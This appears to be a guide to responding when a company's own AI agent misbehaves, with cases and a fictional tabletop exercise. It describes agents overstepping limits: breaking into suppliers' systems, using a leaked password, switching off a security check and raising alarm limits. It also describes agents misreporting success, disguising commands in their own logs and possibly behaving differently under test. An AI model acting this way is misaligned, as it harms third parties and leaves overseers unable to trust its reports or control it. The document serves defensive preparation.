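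An intruder may wipe the logs, but a company doesn't rely on intruders for progress reports, as it does on its own agents. Lemkin's agent was wrong about the restoration and Gupta's was wrong about the folder, though there is no good evidence that either intended to deceive. OpenAI's agents went further, developing a way to make one command look like another in their own records. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7 percent of the transcripts, always as small and obvious trials. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same investigation adds that the agents only rarely seemed to intend to mislead people, as opposed to the scorer. One of the worst examples was a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, submitted under a misleading description. These cases suggest that an agent's own report should not be the only evidence of what it did.

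Agents act faster than people, but speed is less useful for telling agent misconduct from an ordinary cyberattack, because a criminal with an AI tool can be just as fast. Hugging Face recorded roughly 17,600 actions, most of which failed, but the agents could replace a failed approach almost immediately. However, the damage came quickly only at the end. There was plenty of time for somebody to intervene, because two months passed between the first note in the package store and the first breach of Hugging Face's servers.

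Attackers generally hide their identity, but these agents left behind the name of an OpenAI server. Attribution was still slow because nobody recognised the connection until the two companies compared evidence. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company, and for nine days nobody could have ruled out that it had. Lemkin and Crane knew almost immediately which agent was responsible, because it was working for them at the time. A company with hundreds of agents and shared credentials would be closer to OpenAI's position.

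The largest difference is that the company is the source of the harm. OpenAI spent the first days asking whether it was a victim. A company following a conventional response plan starts with that question, then finds out what the intruder took. If its own agent has misbehaved, it also has to look for people outside the company it may have harmed, some of whom will not know yet. It then has legal duties that a plan written for intruders may not cover. The Hugging Face and Anthropic cases are strong evidence for this difference, but the deployers' cases are weaker evidence because the damage mostly stayed within the company and its customers.

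Anderson is therefore right about much of the defence. Ordinary anomaly detection caught the intruders at Hugging Face, and OpenAI's monitoring tools raised alarms three times. Narrower credentials would have prevented the loss at PocketOS. But Brown is right about the judgement needed after an alarm. OpenAI's responders treated the first two alarms as a contained technical problem. The company has since concluded that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its categories of safety or security incident, so it is rewriting its escalation rules.

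### How far the developers' cases apply to deployers

The most severe cases happened in tests of hacking ability, with safeguards reduced and some agents free to work for days. OpenAI says that agents in the same exercises were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software. It also says that the automatic reviewer it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Some of these results are preliminary, and all come from OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in them. Even if they are right, a company that deploys agents benefits only if it leaves the safeguards on.

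Few deployers will ask an agent to break into anything, but an agent may try to do so during ordinary work. In one of the earliest episodes in OpenAI's report, on 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. It could not open them because it had no internet access, so it tried to break into the package store to get them, and failed. Office work often involves missing files and broken links, so a deployer should want to know what its agent does when it cannot finish a task.

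## How to design and run a tabletop exercise on a misbehaving agent

A tabletop exercise cannot answer that question, because no agent takes part. It can show what the company's people would do after an agent did something unexpected. Most of the method comes from older guidance on power cuts, fires and hackers, and a company has to change the scenario much more than the procedure.

### Where the method comes from

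In NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, Grance, Nolan and colleagues (2006) divide an exercise into four stages: designing it, developing the material, conducting the session and evaluating it. They advise starting at least a month ahead for a simple exercise and three months ahead for a large one. Their guide covers exercises within a single organisation, so a company that wants to rehearse an agent's intrusion into a supplier's system has to write the supplier's part itself.

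The US government first held an AI exercise with private companies in June 2024. This was the session at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, and it lasted four hours, according to CISA. The agency's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry, led it. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* gives four objectives for this exercise and a second one that followed:

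- explore how government and industry could share information about cyber incidents involving an AI system
- examine how companies respond to an AI incident with several stages
- find improvements to both sides' response plans
- assess what each side needs in order to work together

The second exercise tested a draft playbook for such cooperation with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. Participants in the first exercise told Axios that an attack on an AI system would need a different playbook from a typical hack (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). A senior official of the collaborative was worried about hackers using AI to work faster and at a larger scale.

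None of the four objectives concerns an agent that acts without instructions. That was understandable in 2024, and the exercises are still a good model for involving outside organisations. But later exercises often have the same gap. In April 2026 the US Army brought 14 senior security executives to the Pentagon for an exercise on speeding up the use of agents for defence (U.S. Army, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, 2026). The Australian government's free exercises, in the National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026), deal with a chatbot that misleads customers, a recruitment tool that may discriminate and a grant application with false citations. *When the Playbook Breaks* (2026), by Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues at Deloitte Italy, lists rogue agents among the incidents a company should plan for, but the exercise it recommends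 is about prompt injection, which requires an outsider.

Scenarios without an attacker deserve more attention. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, 95 percent of which involved no attacker. Those incidents predate today's agents, so the figure is only a rough guide. The Ferncliff script comes closest to what a deployer needs, but after an hour its participants learn that somebody used Harbor's credential from an unfamiliar address before the suspicious ticket existed, and from then on they mostly look for an intruder.

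### Choosing one question and setting objectives

Howard Foard, director of exercises at the consulting firm Booz Allen, first asks clients why they want an exercise. Hurley reports in IT Brew that Foard wants to hear one clear problem, such as a weak plan for communicating in a crisis. Brian Donohue, a researcher at the security company Daylight, warns that companies end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons" when they don't have a clear purpose.

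For an agent, the question might be "If our agent enters a supplier's system on a Saturday night, how soon will someone with the authority to stop it do so?" This is narrow enough to answer in one session, and the answer is a number of minutes. SANS, a company that sells security training, offers nine other questions that a company can time itself answering. For one of them, the company picks a service account at random and establishes what it has done in the last 90 days and what it can reach. The Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) suggests testing containment, recovery and escalation, and the exercise's question could be about any of these.

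The designers then write separate objectives for technical staff and executives. Foard's technical example is to practise the documented procedures while noting where people improvise. His executive example is to decide whether to pay a ransom, and whether the attack is material, while weighing the financial, legal, operational and reputational risks. For a misbehaving agent, the objectives could be:

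- Technical staff: within 15 minutes, list every credential the agent could have used and who can cancel each one, and copy the logs before cancelling any.
- Executives: within 20 minutes, decide whether the agent stays off and who will speak to the supplier, and explain the decision without assuming a cause.

Everyone should agree on the time limits before the session, because a group that sets them afterwards will probably choose limits it met. The company should also time its response rather than rely on confidence. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports a survey by the monitoring company WanAware in which nine in ten IT leaders said they could root out rogue agents, but only 26 percent thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes. WanAware benefits from the second figure because it sells monitoring, but a company can easily check how quickly it can measure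 an agent's impact.

### Choosing the participants

The people in the room should be those who would make the decisions in a real incident. For an agent that can reach other organisations, that usually means eight:

- a security lead, who decides whether an alert is an incident and protects the evidence
- an engineer who knows how to stop the agent and what else would stop with it
- the agent owner, who knows what the agent had permission to do
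- a lawyer, who knows what the contracts require
- a privacy specialist, who works out whose data the agent touched
- a communications manager, who has no other job during the incident
- an executive who can accept the cost of a shutdown
- one director, who hears what the plan would send to the board and asks questions but gives no orders

A facilitator leads the discussion, and a data collector writes down what happens. In a company of Ferncliff's size, one person may have to fill three of these roles. The National AI Centre recommends only three to five participants and thinks anyone can facilitate. But Grance and colleagues expect both the facilitator and the data collector to know the response plan thoroughly, and their approach is safer when the discussion turns to credentials and logs.

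Grance and colleagues also recommend that senior and operational staff practise separately before practising together. When an agent misbehaves, the response is often weakest when an engineer has to ask an executive for a decision, and separate sessions would not test this. A company with time for only one session should therefore probably combine the groups. Meghnagi and colleagues list at least four groups that could naturally take charge of an AI incident (security, the AI platform team, the application's owner, and the privacy or legal office) and warn that nobody responds if the company hasn't settled their roles.

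### Writing the scenario and the injects

The best material for a scenario is the company's own list of agents. In slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, Robert Saul, who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, described four preparations for each AI system: listing every identity and key it uses, mapping where its data comes from and goes, writing down how it tends to fail, and drawing up one decision tree for containing it that includes the consequences of doing nothing (Saul, 2026).

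The designers pick an agent from that list, give it an ordinary task and put an obstacle in its way. An engineer who won't take part in the exercise then checks that each step of the scenario could happen, for example whether the agent can read support tickets and whether any tickets contain passwords. If the engineer finds a password that still works, the company should cancel it that day and not save it for the exercise.

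The scenario should be short. Grance and colleagues observed that participants given a long, detailed story spend their time looking for flaws in it. The detail belongs in the injects, which are new developments introduced during the exercise. Each one should change what a sensible person would do next. Hurley's article mentions complications such as failed tools, shortages of time and a chief information officer stuck in a lift.

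Setting the scenario on a weekend is realistic. In its account of the affected company's debrief on the July 2026 intrusion, SANS reports that alerts went off, but over a weekend and at too low a severity, so the system never called the person on duty.

At least one inject should support a theory that later proves wrong. In the Ferncliff script, the model's provider has just released an update, and the agent owner starts drafting a note to customers blaming the update. People like such a theory because it would end the discussion. The designers should leave the cause open for as long as they can. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue agents, participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the agents themselves. They were advising a president, but a company faces a smaller version of this problem when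 it has to choose between apologising to a supplier and calling the police.

### Running the session

An exercise with five injects takes a little over two hours, with 10 minutes for the introduction, 20 for each inject and 20 for the discussion afterwards. A company with only 90 minutes could use three. Participants see the scenario for the first time on the day, and the facilitator begins by saying that the exercise is meant to find gaps in the company's procedures, not to assign blame.

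Vague answers are the facilitator's main difficulty. The National AI Centre suggests responding to "We would check the policy" by asking which policy, who owns it and where the company keeps it. In an exercise about agents, another useful question is, "Could you do that tonight, from home, with the access you have now?"

The data collector keeps two clocks, one for the time in the story and one for the time in the room. For each decision, the record should contain:

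1. when the facilitator finished reading the inject
2. when somebody made the decision, and who it was
3. what evidence that person relied on
4. which written rule gave that person the authority

The fourth entry is often blank, and a blank counts as a finding. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* describes an analyst who detects an intruder but doesn't know who can approve disabling the account, so nothing happens next.

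Right after the discussion of the last inject, the facilitator asks what went well, who needs more training and which parts of the plan need changing. The facilitator and data collector then compare notes on their own. CISA (2020) recommends that they agree on three strengths and three areas for improvement while their memories are fresh.

### A constructed example: the password in the support ticket

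The companies, agent and figures in this example are fictional. Brackwater runs refrigerated warehouses. Its agent, Fettle, reads fault reports, checks each machine's service history and books repairs. Every Saturday night Fettle collects new service records from Pellan, the supplier that maintains the machines, through an account that shows only Brackwater's equipment.

This Saturday the account returns an access error. Fettle searches the support tickets for the error message and finds a ticket from March in which a Pellan technician pasted a service credential. It uses the credential to enter Pellan's database, copies 4,000 records and reports success.

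The facilitator knows all this, but the participants don't. They have to consider whether the cause was a fault, a hijack or the agent's own choice. A fault might be that the connector, the program that links Fettle to Pellan, automatically tries any password it finds.

#### 0 minutes: Saturday, 21:00

The on-call engineer gets a low-priority alert. Fettle has added 4,000 records to the maintenance system, although the weekly update usually contains about 600. Fettle's own report at 20:50 reads, "Service histories updated successfully."

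- Known: Fettle met an access error at 20:20 and reported success half an hour later.
- Uncertain: the cause could be any of the three. Pellan may simply have sent a faulty file.
- Decision: whether to pause Fettle now, and whom to wake.
- Good answer: the engineer pauses Fettle, leaves its logs and files alone, calls the agent owner and starts a timed record.
- Poor answer: the engineer accepts the success report and leaves the alert until Monday. Deleting the extra records to tidy up would be worse, because it destroys evidence.

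Some participants will want to let Fettle run and watch it rather than pause it. Brennen says a response policy should settle this choice in advance, and she recommends a short-term containment plan for every AI system because it can take weeks to understand a failure. Pausing Fettle is an easy choice because a pause on a Saturday night does Brackwater very little harm.

#### 40 minutes: Saturday, 21:40

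The agent owner has read the log and found that Fettle's account entered Pellan's database with a credential from a support ticket. Under the response plan, only the chief operating officer may shut Fettle down completely, and she is on a flight until morning.

- Known: somebody or something using Fettle's account has entered a supplier's system with the supplier's own credential.
- Uncertain: all three explanations remain possible. Nobody has examined the connector or searched the tickets for hidden instructions.
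- Decision: who may shut Fettle down in the officer's absence, and who will contact Pellan tonight.
- Good answer: the most senior person available orders the shutdown and writes down why. The engineer copies the logs and then withdraws all of Fettle's permissions. Someone rings Pellan's emergency number to ask it to cancel the credential, gets a recorded message, and leaves the facts and a number to call.
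- Poor answer: an engineer logs in with the credential to see what Fettle saw. That would be a second unauthorised entry, this time by a person.

Switching off one machine may not be enough. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in NIST's May workshop noted that an agent can act through several tools and connected services. Containment therefore has to cover everything the agent has permission to use. The order of containment steps also matters, because cancelling a credential can remove a lead for investigators. If people in the exercise argue about whether to tell the chief executive, the facilitator should ask to see the escalation trigger and move on.

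#### 3 hours: Sunday, midnight

A security analyst has found a 20:12 login to Fettle's control panel from an address in Portugal, where Brackwater has no office. She thinks an outsider has taken over the agent. The communications manager starts drafting a message to Pellan about an attack on both companies.

- Known: somebody opened the control panel eight minutes before the access error. No log shows that the visitor gave Fettle an instruction.
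- Uncertain: a hijack now looks likeliest, but the timing could be a coincidence. The team still hasn't ruled out a faulty connector or the agent's own choice.
- Decision: whether to tell Pellan, the insurer or the police that this was an attack.
- Good answer: the team ends the session and changes the panel's passwords. One person finds out whose login it was and what the visitor did, while another keeps tracing Fettle's steps. Any message sent tonight describes the cause as unknown.
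- Poor answer: the team announces an attack, stops examining Fettle and plans to restart it with new passwords.

This inject turns out to be wrong. Its theory is attractive because it would make Brackwater a victim, and in July OpenAI also began by asking whether it was a victim. A good team acts on the theory where that is easy, by changing the passwords, but doesn't tell anybody that it is true.

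#### 20 hours: Sunday, 17:00

The facilitator reads a correction saying that the login belonged to a Brackwater engineer on holiday in Lisbon, who had looked at a dashboard and changed nothing. Pellan's head of security then telephones. She has heard the message and found the login in her own records. She wants to know whether Brackwater broke into her system, what it took, who else has the data, and how Brackwater can be sure that the software has stopped.

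- Known: Fettle is off. Of the 4,000 records, 3,400 concern Pellan's other customers and include the names and telephone numbers of their staff.
- Uncertain: the hijack theory has lost its main evidence, but a ticket may still contain hidden instructions. The connector may be faulty, or Fettle may have chosen the step itself. Nobody knows whether the overnight backup has made more copies of the records.
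- Decision: who speaks for Brackwater, and how much that person admits before anyone knows the cause.
- Good answer: the executive takes the call with the lawyer listening. He says that Brackwater's agent entered the database with a credential from a ticket and copied about 4,000 records, that it is off, and that nobody knows why it did so. He asks Pellan to cancel the credential and compare login records. They agree to lock the copied data away until both sides have the evidence they need, and they set a time for the next call.
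- Poor answer: the executive says that Brackwater's systems recorded a normal update and that he has seen no sign of unauthorised access. Or he blames Pellan for leaving a password in a ticket, which is partly fair but answers none of her questions.

Someone from outside the group should play the caller, preferably over a real telephone, because people are more careful when they can see the facilitator's face. The first poor answer is to repeat Fettle's own report. The Mitiga executive in TechRadar advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim to check against the log of the system it entered. In this scenario that log belongs to Pellan, so Brackwater has to ask for it.

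Twenty hours is quick compared with real cases. The same article reports that a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. During this inject, the lawyer should also check which notification deadlines have started to run.

#### 3 days: Tuesday, 21:00

In their first review, the investigators found that the connector cannot try other passwords, and they found no hidden instructions in anything Fettle read. They also put a fake password in a fake ticket and ran a copy of Fettle ten times in an isolated environment. The copy used the password in three runs. 140 repairs are overdue, and the maintenance manager wants Fettle back by morning.

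- Known: nothing supports a fault or a hijack, and the copy has done the same thing without instructions.
- Uncertain: the agent's own choice is much the likeliest explanation, but nobody can say why the copy used the password in three runs and not in the other seven. The investigators could also have missed a hidden instruction in the original incident.
- Decision: whether to restart Fettle, and with what limits.
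- Good answer: Fettle stays off while staff book the urgent repairs by hand. Before it returns, engineers remove passwords from the tickets, restrict its connections to the approved account, and check that the logging and the off switch work. It returns with permission to read but not to change anything, and a named executive signs the decision.
- Poor answer: the agent owner adds a line to Fettle's instructions that forbids the use of other people's passwords, and switches it back on that night.

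OpenAI's agents crossed limits that they had acknowledged, so the poor answer is inadequate even though it takes only five minutes. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want operators to confirm before a restart that monitoring, logging, network limits and shutdown all work. Ten clean runs would not have cleared Fettle either. Meghnagi and colleagues explain that the same input can lead an AI system to misbehave in one session and not in the next, so investigators have to rely mainly on the original logs. A company that didn't keep its prompts, outputs and tool calls would have very little to discuss at this point in the exercise.

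### Four other scenarios

Other businesses can use the same pattern, in which an agent with a legitimate goal meets an obstacle and takes a step that nobody authorised. The scenarios in the table are also invented.

| Business and agent | What the agent does | Early theory that proves wrong | Decision to rehearse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group: appointments agent | Cancels 300 follow-up visits to bring the average waiting time below its target | A clinic manager ordered the cancellations | Whether to restore every visit at once or have nurses find the urgent patients first |
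| Insurer: claims agent | Uploads 900 medical letters to a public translation website when the approved translation tool is down | The approved tool's supplier leaked the letters | What to tell claimants before anyone knows who has seen the letters |
| Software company: coding agent | Switches off a failing security check so that a release can go out on time | A new employee switched it off | Whether to withdraw a release that customers have already installed |
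| Water utility: pump-scheduling agent | Raises an alarm limit to keep a pump running and complete the schedule | A pressure sensor is faulty | Whether to run the pumps by hand overnight with half the usual staff |

The hospital's agent stays within its permissions, so the security team may reasonably say there has been no breach, even though patients have lost their appointments. In such cases, Canary Trap, a security firm that sells exercises, suggests asking whether the event is a defect, an incident or both. The answer determines whether anyone outside the product team hears about it. The water utility has the least time to discuss causes, so its participants should practise switching to manual control before they know whether the sensor or the agent is at fault.

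### A scoring sheet

Organisers often hand out a feedback form at the end and treat the replies as the result, but participants can rate an exercise highly even if nobody stopped the agent. Domestic Preparedness criticises a sample form from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, which asks participants for their opinion of eight general statements and does not connect them to the exercise's objectives.

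The sheet below is for the Brackwater example. The data collector fills it in from the timed record, and all times are minutes in the room.

| What to check | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the agent | Someone with written authority pauses it within 10 minutes of the first inject | Someone pauses it later, or without written authority | Nobody pauses it |
| Incident lead | Everyone can name the same person | The group chooses a lead only after a delay | Nobody leads |
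| Evidence | The team copies the logs before withdrawing access | The team remembers the logs afterwards | Someone deletes or alters evidence |
| The agent's own report | The team checks it against another system's log | The team doubts it but doesn't check | The team treats it as fact |
| Credentials | Engineers list all those within the agent's reach and who can cancel each | Engineers list only the one it used | Engineers cannot produce a list |
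| Cause | The team keeps three explanations open and looks for evidence to separate them | The team keeps them open but assigns nobody to look | The team settles on the hijack theory |
| Supplier | Someone contacts Pellan on the first night with known facts only | Someone contacts Pellan late, or offers guesses | Brackwater denies the entry or only blames Pellan |
| People affected | The privacy specialist finds out whose records they are and where copies went | The specialist finds out one of the two | Nobody asks |
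| Executive and director | Both hear when the plan requires, and the director gives no orders | One of them hears late | The plan doesn't specify when they should hear |
| Restart | The team writes conditions and names who must sign | The team writes conditions, but nobody has to sign | Fettle restarts with only a new instruction |

The maximum score is 20. The total is useful mainly for comparing one company's sessions with each other, and only when the scenarios are about equally hard. A zero in either of the first two rows should lead to a repair, whatever the total. The ten-minute limit is a starting point, and a company whose agent controls machinery would want a much shorter one.

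### Turning findings into repairs

After the session, the facilitator and data collector write a report on what happened and what should change. CISA's handbook for planners (2023) has the organisers draft this report together with an improvement plan and discuss it at a meeting before distributing the final version. At the meeting, engineers can object if they think a proposed fix won't work.

The National AI Centre recommends choosing between one and three actions that the organisation could realistically carry out in the next few months. If Brackwater held its exercise on Monday 1 February 2027, its list might be:

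1. By 5 February, the chief operating officer gives on-call engineers written authority to shut Fettle down.
2. By 12 February, the head of procurement exchanges 24-hour telephone numbers with Pellan and every other supplier whose systems an agent can reach.
3. By 1 March, the head of support removes passwords from old tickets and installs a filter that rejects new ones.

Each repair has one owner, who should also have to show that it works. For the first repair, an engineer could switch Fettle off on a quiet weekday. For the second, somebody could ring Pellan's number on a Saturday night.

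## Whether discussion exercises work and what live tests add

Calling Pellan's number on a Saturday night is a small live test. It takes a minute and shows Brackwater whether anybody answers, whereas a discussion can only show that people believe somebody will. Some research has looked at whether discussion exercises prepare people, but most of it measures what participants thought of the exercise, and very little examines how they later perform in a real emergency.

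### What researchers have measured

There is little evidence on whether discussion exercises work for cybersecurity. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues examined 140 academic papers for *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024) and found only 14 about educational exercises in which teams practised for IT or industrial control incidents. Three of the 14 assessed the participants. Six discussed whether the exercise itself had worked, but they relied on debriefs, surveys and simple counts, and none reported a specific research method.

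Some of the same researchers now run exercises on software that records what each team does. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and Horák, 2026) draws 24 practical lessons from 25 exercises with 743 participants, mostly connected with university courses. The sample is large for this field, but the lessons are about running exercises and don't show how participants would handle a real incident.

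Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, used the same software to study 23 teams with 76 learners. The teams had about 90 minutes to complete up to 18 tasks, such as blocking a suspicious address. The researchers compared the kind of thinking each task required with the kind shown in the team's emails. Teams were less likely to complete a task when the two didn't match, but the comparison explained only about 4 percent of the variation in results. A statistical model that used the text of the emails and the record of the team's actions predicted success much better. Given one completed and one uncompleted task, it picked out the completed one about 80 percent of the time. This is a reason to record what people do in an exercise, as Brackwater's data collector did. But the model predicted success within the exercise,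 which may not carry over to a real incident.

Emergency planners have studied exercises for longer, but their studies have similar weaknesses. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007) evaluated 31 exercises with American health departments using participants' self-evaluations, feedback forms and reports written afterwards. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies, ten of which described a single exercise. It describes the effect of exercises on real emergencies as an underdeveloped area of research.

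Confidence is easy to measure, but it can rise after an exercise even when knowledge barely changes. In Sena, Forde and colleagues (2021), *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise*, 18 trainee doctors attended a two-hour session on a mass casualty incident. Their confidence rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, while their scores on a knowledge test went from 63 to 64 percent. Only 13 answered the second survey, but all 13 called the exercise an effective way to teach. A similar result at a company would be a concern, because executives who feel ready may see less need to test anything.

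Other exercises did teach people something. *Effect of a Tabletop Program for Training Emerging Infectious Disease Responses* reports that nurses at small and medium-sized hospitals scored higher on knowledge after the programme. *Multi-stakeholder disaster healthcare training as a figurine-based tabletop simulation* reports higher questionnaire scores among 78 participants in India, although their training also included lectures. Exercises can probably teach facts when organisers design them to do so.

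Most companies hold exercises to find gaps in their plans, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers Asia, the Middle East and Africa, participants rated the exercises lowest for identifying key gaps. Yet countries that had practised together reported that doing so improved their response to the 2009 flu pandemic.

### Two exercises before the Manchester bombing

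In March 2017 health services in Greater Manchester held two exercises a week apart. Exercise Elsa was a one-day tabletop exercise in which 108 people, mainly commanders, talked through an incident with about 400 casualties. In Exercise Socrates, ambulance services and hospitals dealt with 187 simulated casualties in real time. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and the same services used the plan for sending patients to hospitals that they had practised in March.

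Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks that year, nearly all of them in Manchester, and interviewed 21. Of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their response. Only five of the 13 who had attended Elsa said the same. (Eight people attended both and count in both groups.) Some interviewees gave examples. One had left space in the operating theatres for head injuries, which they had not known to do before the exercise.

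This is the best evidence here that practising helps more than talking, but it is weak. The groups are small, and Elsa was mainly for commanders, whereas most survey respondents had done operational work on the night. Staff who had attended an exercise felt better prepared by their training than those who hadn't, but they did not rate their own performance higher or report clearer roles. Skryabina and colleagues call their evidence strong and objective, which overstates it, because the study relies on people's own impressions.

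Better evidence is hard to collect because large emergencies are rare. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* points out that researchers have too few events to test statistically what improves a response. Serious misconduct by companies' agents is also too rare for such tests, at least for now.

### Breach costs and tested plans

Sellers of exercises often make a financial argument instead. CSO Online's *The tabletop exercise grows up* (2026), by two people who are building an exercise product, cites IBM's 2025 report as finding that organisations that tested their incident response at least twice a year saved an average of $1.49 million per breach. That would be a third of the average cost of a breach, which IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) put at $4.44 million. The $1.49 million figure is second-hand and may come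 from an older edition, so a company should check it with IBM before showing it to directors.

IBM's 2026 report covers 602 organisations that had suffered a breach and gives their average cost as $4.99 million. A search found no 2026 figure comparing organisations with and without tested response plans. According to Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026), building security into software development lowered costs most, followed by managing identities and access.

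Even if the $1.49 million is right, it does not show that testing saved the money. Companies that test twice a year probably also have more security staff, better backups and lawyers on call, and any of these could make a breach cheaper. IBM also associates AI and automation with savings of $1.93 million per breach, but the two figures can't simply be added together, because the same well-funded companies may do both. The sample leaves out organisations that had no breach, so it can't be used to tell whether testing prevents one. If an agent wrongly changed bookings without exposing any data, the incident might not count as a breach.

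To show that a tabletop exercise causes any improvement, someone would have to choose at random who attends. A company with 40 agents could try this on a small scale by sending 20 randomly chosen agent owners to an exercise, running the same unannounced stop test on all 40 agents, and comparing how quickly the two groups stop their agents.

### RAND's exercise on rogue agents

A search found no study testing whether exercises improve a company's response to misconduct by its own agents. The closest thing to one is an exercise about rogue agents that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, the players took the roles of senior officials on the National Security Council.

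They first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. One week later in the story, they learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun taking over factories.

The players played the part of government officials. RAND counted 17 of the 50 as current or former government principals or staff, and the other 33 as analysts. In one run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts. The players' choices are therefore a poor guide to what a government would do, and an even poorer guide to what a company would do.

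The gaps the players found are more useful. In every run they wanted to shut down the riskiest systems and leave the rest running, but they didn't know which systems those were or whether a selective shutdown was possible. They would have needed help from the manufacturers, some of which were abroad. Some players thought that off switches might have to be physically built into the machines, in case the software was compromised. The players also looked for steps worth taking no matter who was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have reached. Pausing Fettle before anyone knew the cause follows the same reasoning.

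RAND's analysts drew these findings from notes of the discussions. They did not measure what the players learned, and they made small changes to the scenario between runs. The exercise shows that a two-hour discussion can reveal a missing capability, but the players still had no list of things they could switch off afterward.

### Five live tests

In a live test, people operate the real controls instead of describing what they would do. The nine readiness questions from SANS are a good place to start. Several of them, such as whether the limits on the company's agents work, call for a live test. Others are better suited to discussion, such as what the company would do if a supplier's internal test broke into its systems.

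The pass marks in the table are suggestions, and SANS does not set any. A company should tighten them for agents that could do serious harm quickly.

| Test | What to time | What counts as a pass | How to protect production |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every agent and its owner | From the request to the finished list | One working day; an independent search finds no other agents, and every owner confirms | Only read records, and switch nothing off |
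| Halt a chosen agent | From the order to the agent's last action in any system's log | Five minutes; nothing restarts, and staff can finish the work | Use a copy with invented data first, then a low-risk live agent at a quiet hour |
| Withdraw its credentials | From the order until every system refuses them | 15 minutes; no other service fails | Practise on duplicate credentials, and check what else uses the real ones |
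| Reconstruct its last 90 days | From choosing the account to a written history | One working day; the history includes ten actions that a second person picks from other systems' logs | Work on a copy of the logs, and limit who can see personal data |
| Rotate all service credentials | From the start until systems refuse the last old credential | One weekend; every service works with its new credential | Issue new credentials first, switch over in small batches, and keep a way back |

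People who list agents from memory will forget some, so somebody who did not write the list should check service accounts, network records and invoices from AI providers for any that are missing. Many companies will find a few, since nearly seven in ten of the breached organisations in IBM's 2026 report had no policies for managing AI or spotting unapproved use, according to Help Net Security. A company fails the test if an agent's listed owner has left. The list should also include each agent's credentials and how to stop it, because the other tests need both.

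For the stop test, Ferncliff could ask a copy of Harbor to correct 50 invented guest names and order it to stop after the 20th. If the control panel shows "stopped" after 20 seconds but the booking database records a final change after three minutes and ten seconds, the longer time is the result. The tester then checks any work that Harbor had queued or passed to other software, and waits until after Harbor's next scheduled start, because some systems automatically restart a stopped program.

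Halting an agent does not cancel its credentials, so a second copy of the agent or a thief could still use them. Many systems also exchange a key for a temporary pass that stays valid for a while after someone cancels the key. The tester should therefore keep making a harmless, read-only request with each credential until every system refuses it. If Harbor shares its key with the nightly billing script, cancelling the key will also stop billing, and it is better for Ferncliff to discover this in a test than during an incident.

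SANS's test of activity logs uses a randomly chosen service account, so the team can't pick one with tidy records. A company that keeps logs for only 30 days fails at once and has to start keeping them for longer. SANS also asks whether the company could prove that nobody had tampered with its evidence, or could only say that it had found no sign of tampering. To prove it, the company needs a copy of the logs where the agent cannot change them. This precaution is reasonable because OpenAI's agents experimented with disguising commands in their own records.

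Rotation means issuing new credentials and cancelling the old ones. It is the riskiest of the five tests, because one forgotten script can bring down a service. SANS asks when a company last did it "for real rather than on paper". The gradual method in the table, which runs the old and new credentials side by side, is safe, but an emergency may not leave time for it. So the team should also count the services that would have failed if it had cancelled all the old credentials at once. A company that knows this number can decide much faster whether an emergency rotation is worth the damage.

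### The case for stop tests, and their limits

A stop test can contradict what everyone in the room believes, much as Harbor's overdue credential contradicted Ferncliff's policy. CSO Online says most tabletop exercises test whether people know the plan, not whether they can carry it out. Its writers have a product to sell, but the Manchester survey gives some support to their claim. A stop test for an agent like Harbor is also easy enough to repeat whenever the model or its permissions change.

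Repeating tests is important because a few successes prove little. An agent that failed to stop one time in four would still pass ten tests in a row about 6 percent of the time.

The conditions of the test matter even more. In a planned test, the agent has an easy task and an engineer is waiting to stop it. In a real event, the agent may have started other programs or found credentials that nobody knew it had. A model may also behave differently when it thinks it is being tested, as Anthropic's blackmail experiment suggested. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates accidental loss of control from cases in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control. It recommends something like a circuit breaker for the first and escalating measures for the second. The paper covers far graver events than most deployers will face, but the distinction still applies, because a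 test that stops a cooperative agent covers only the first case.

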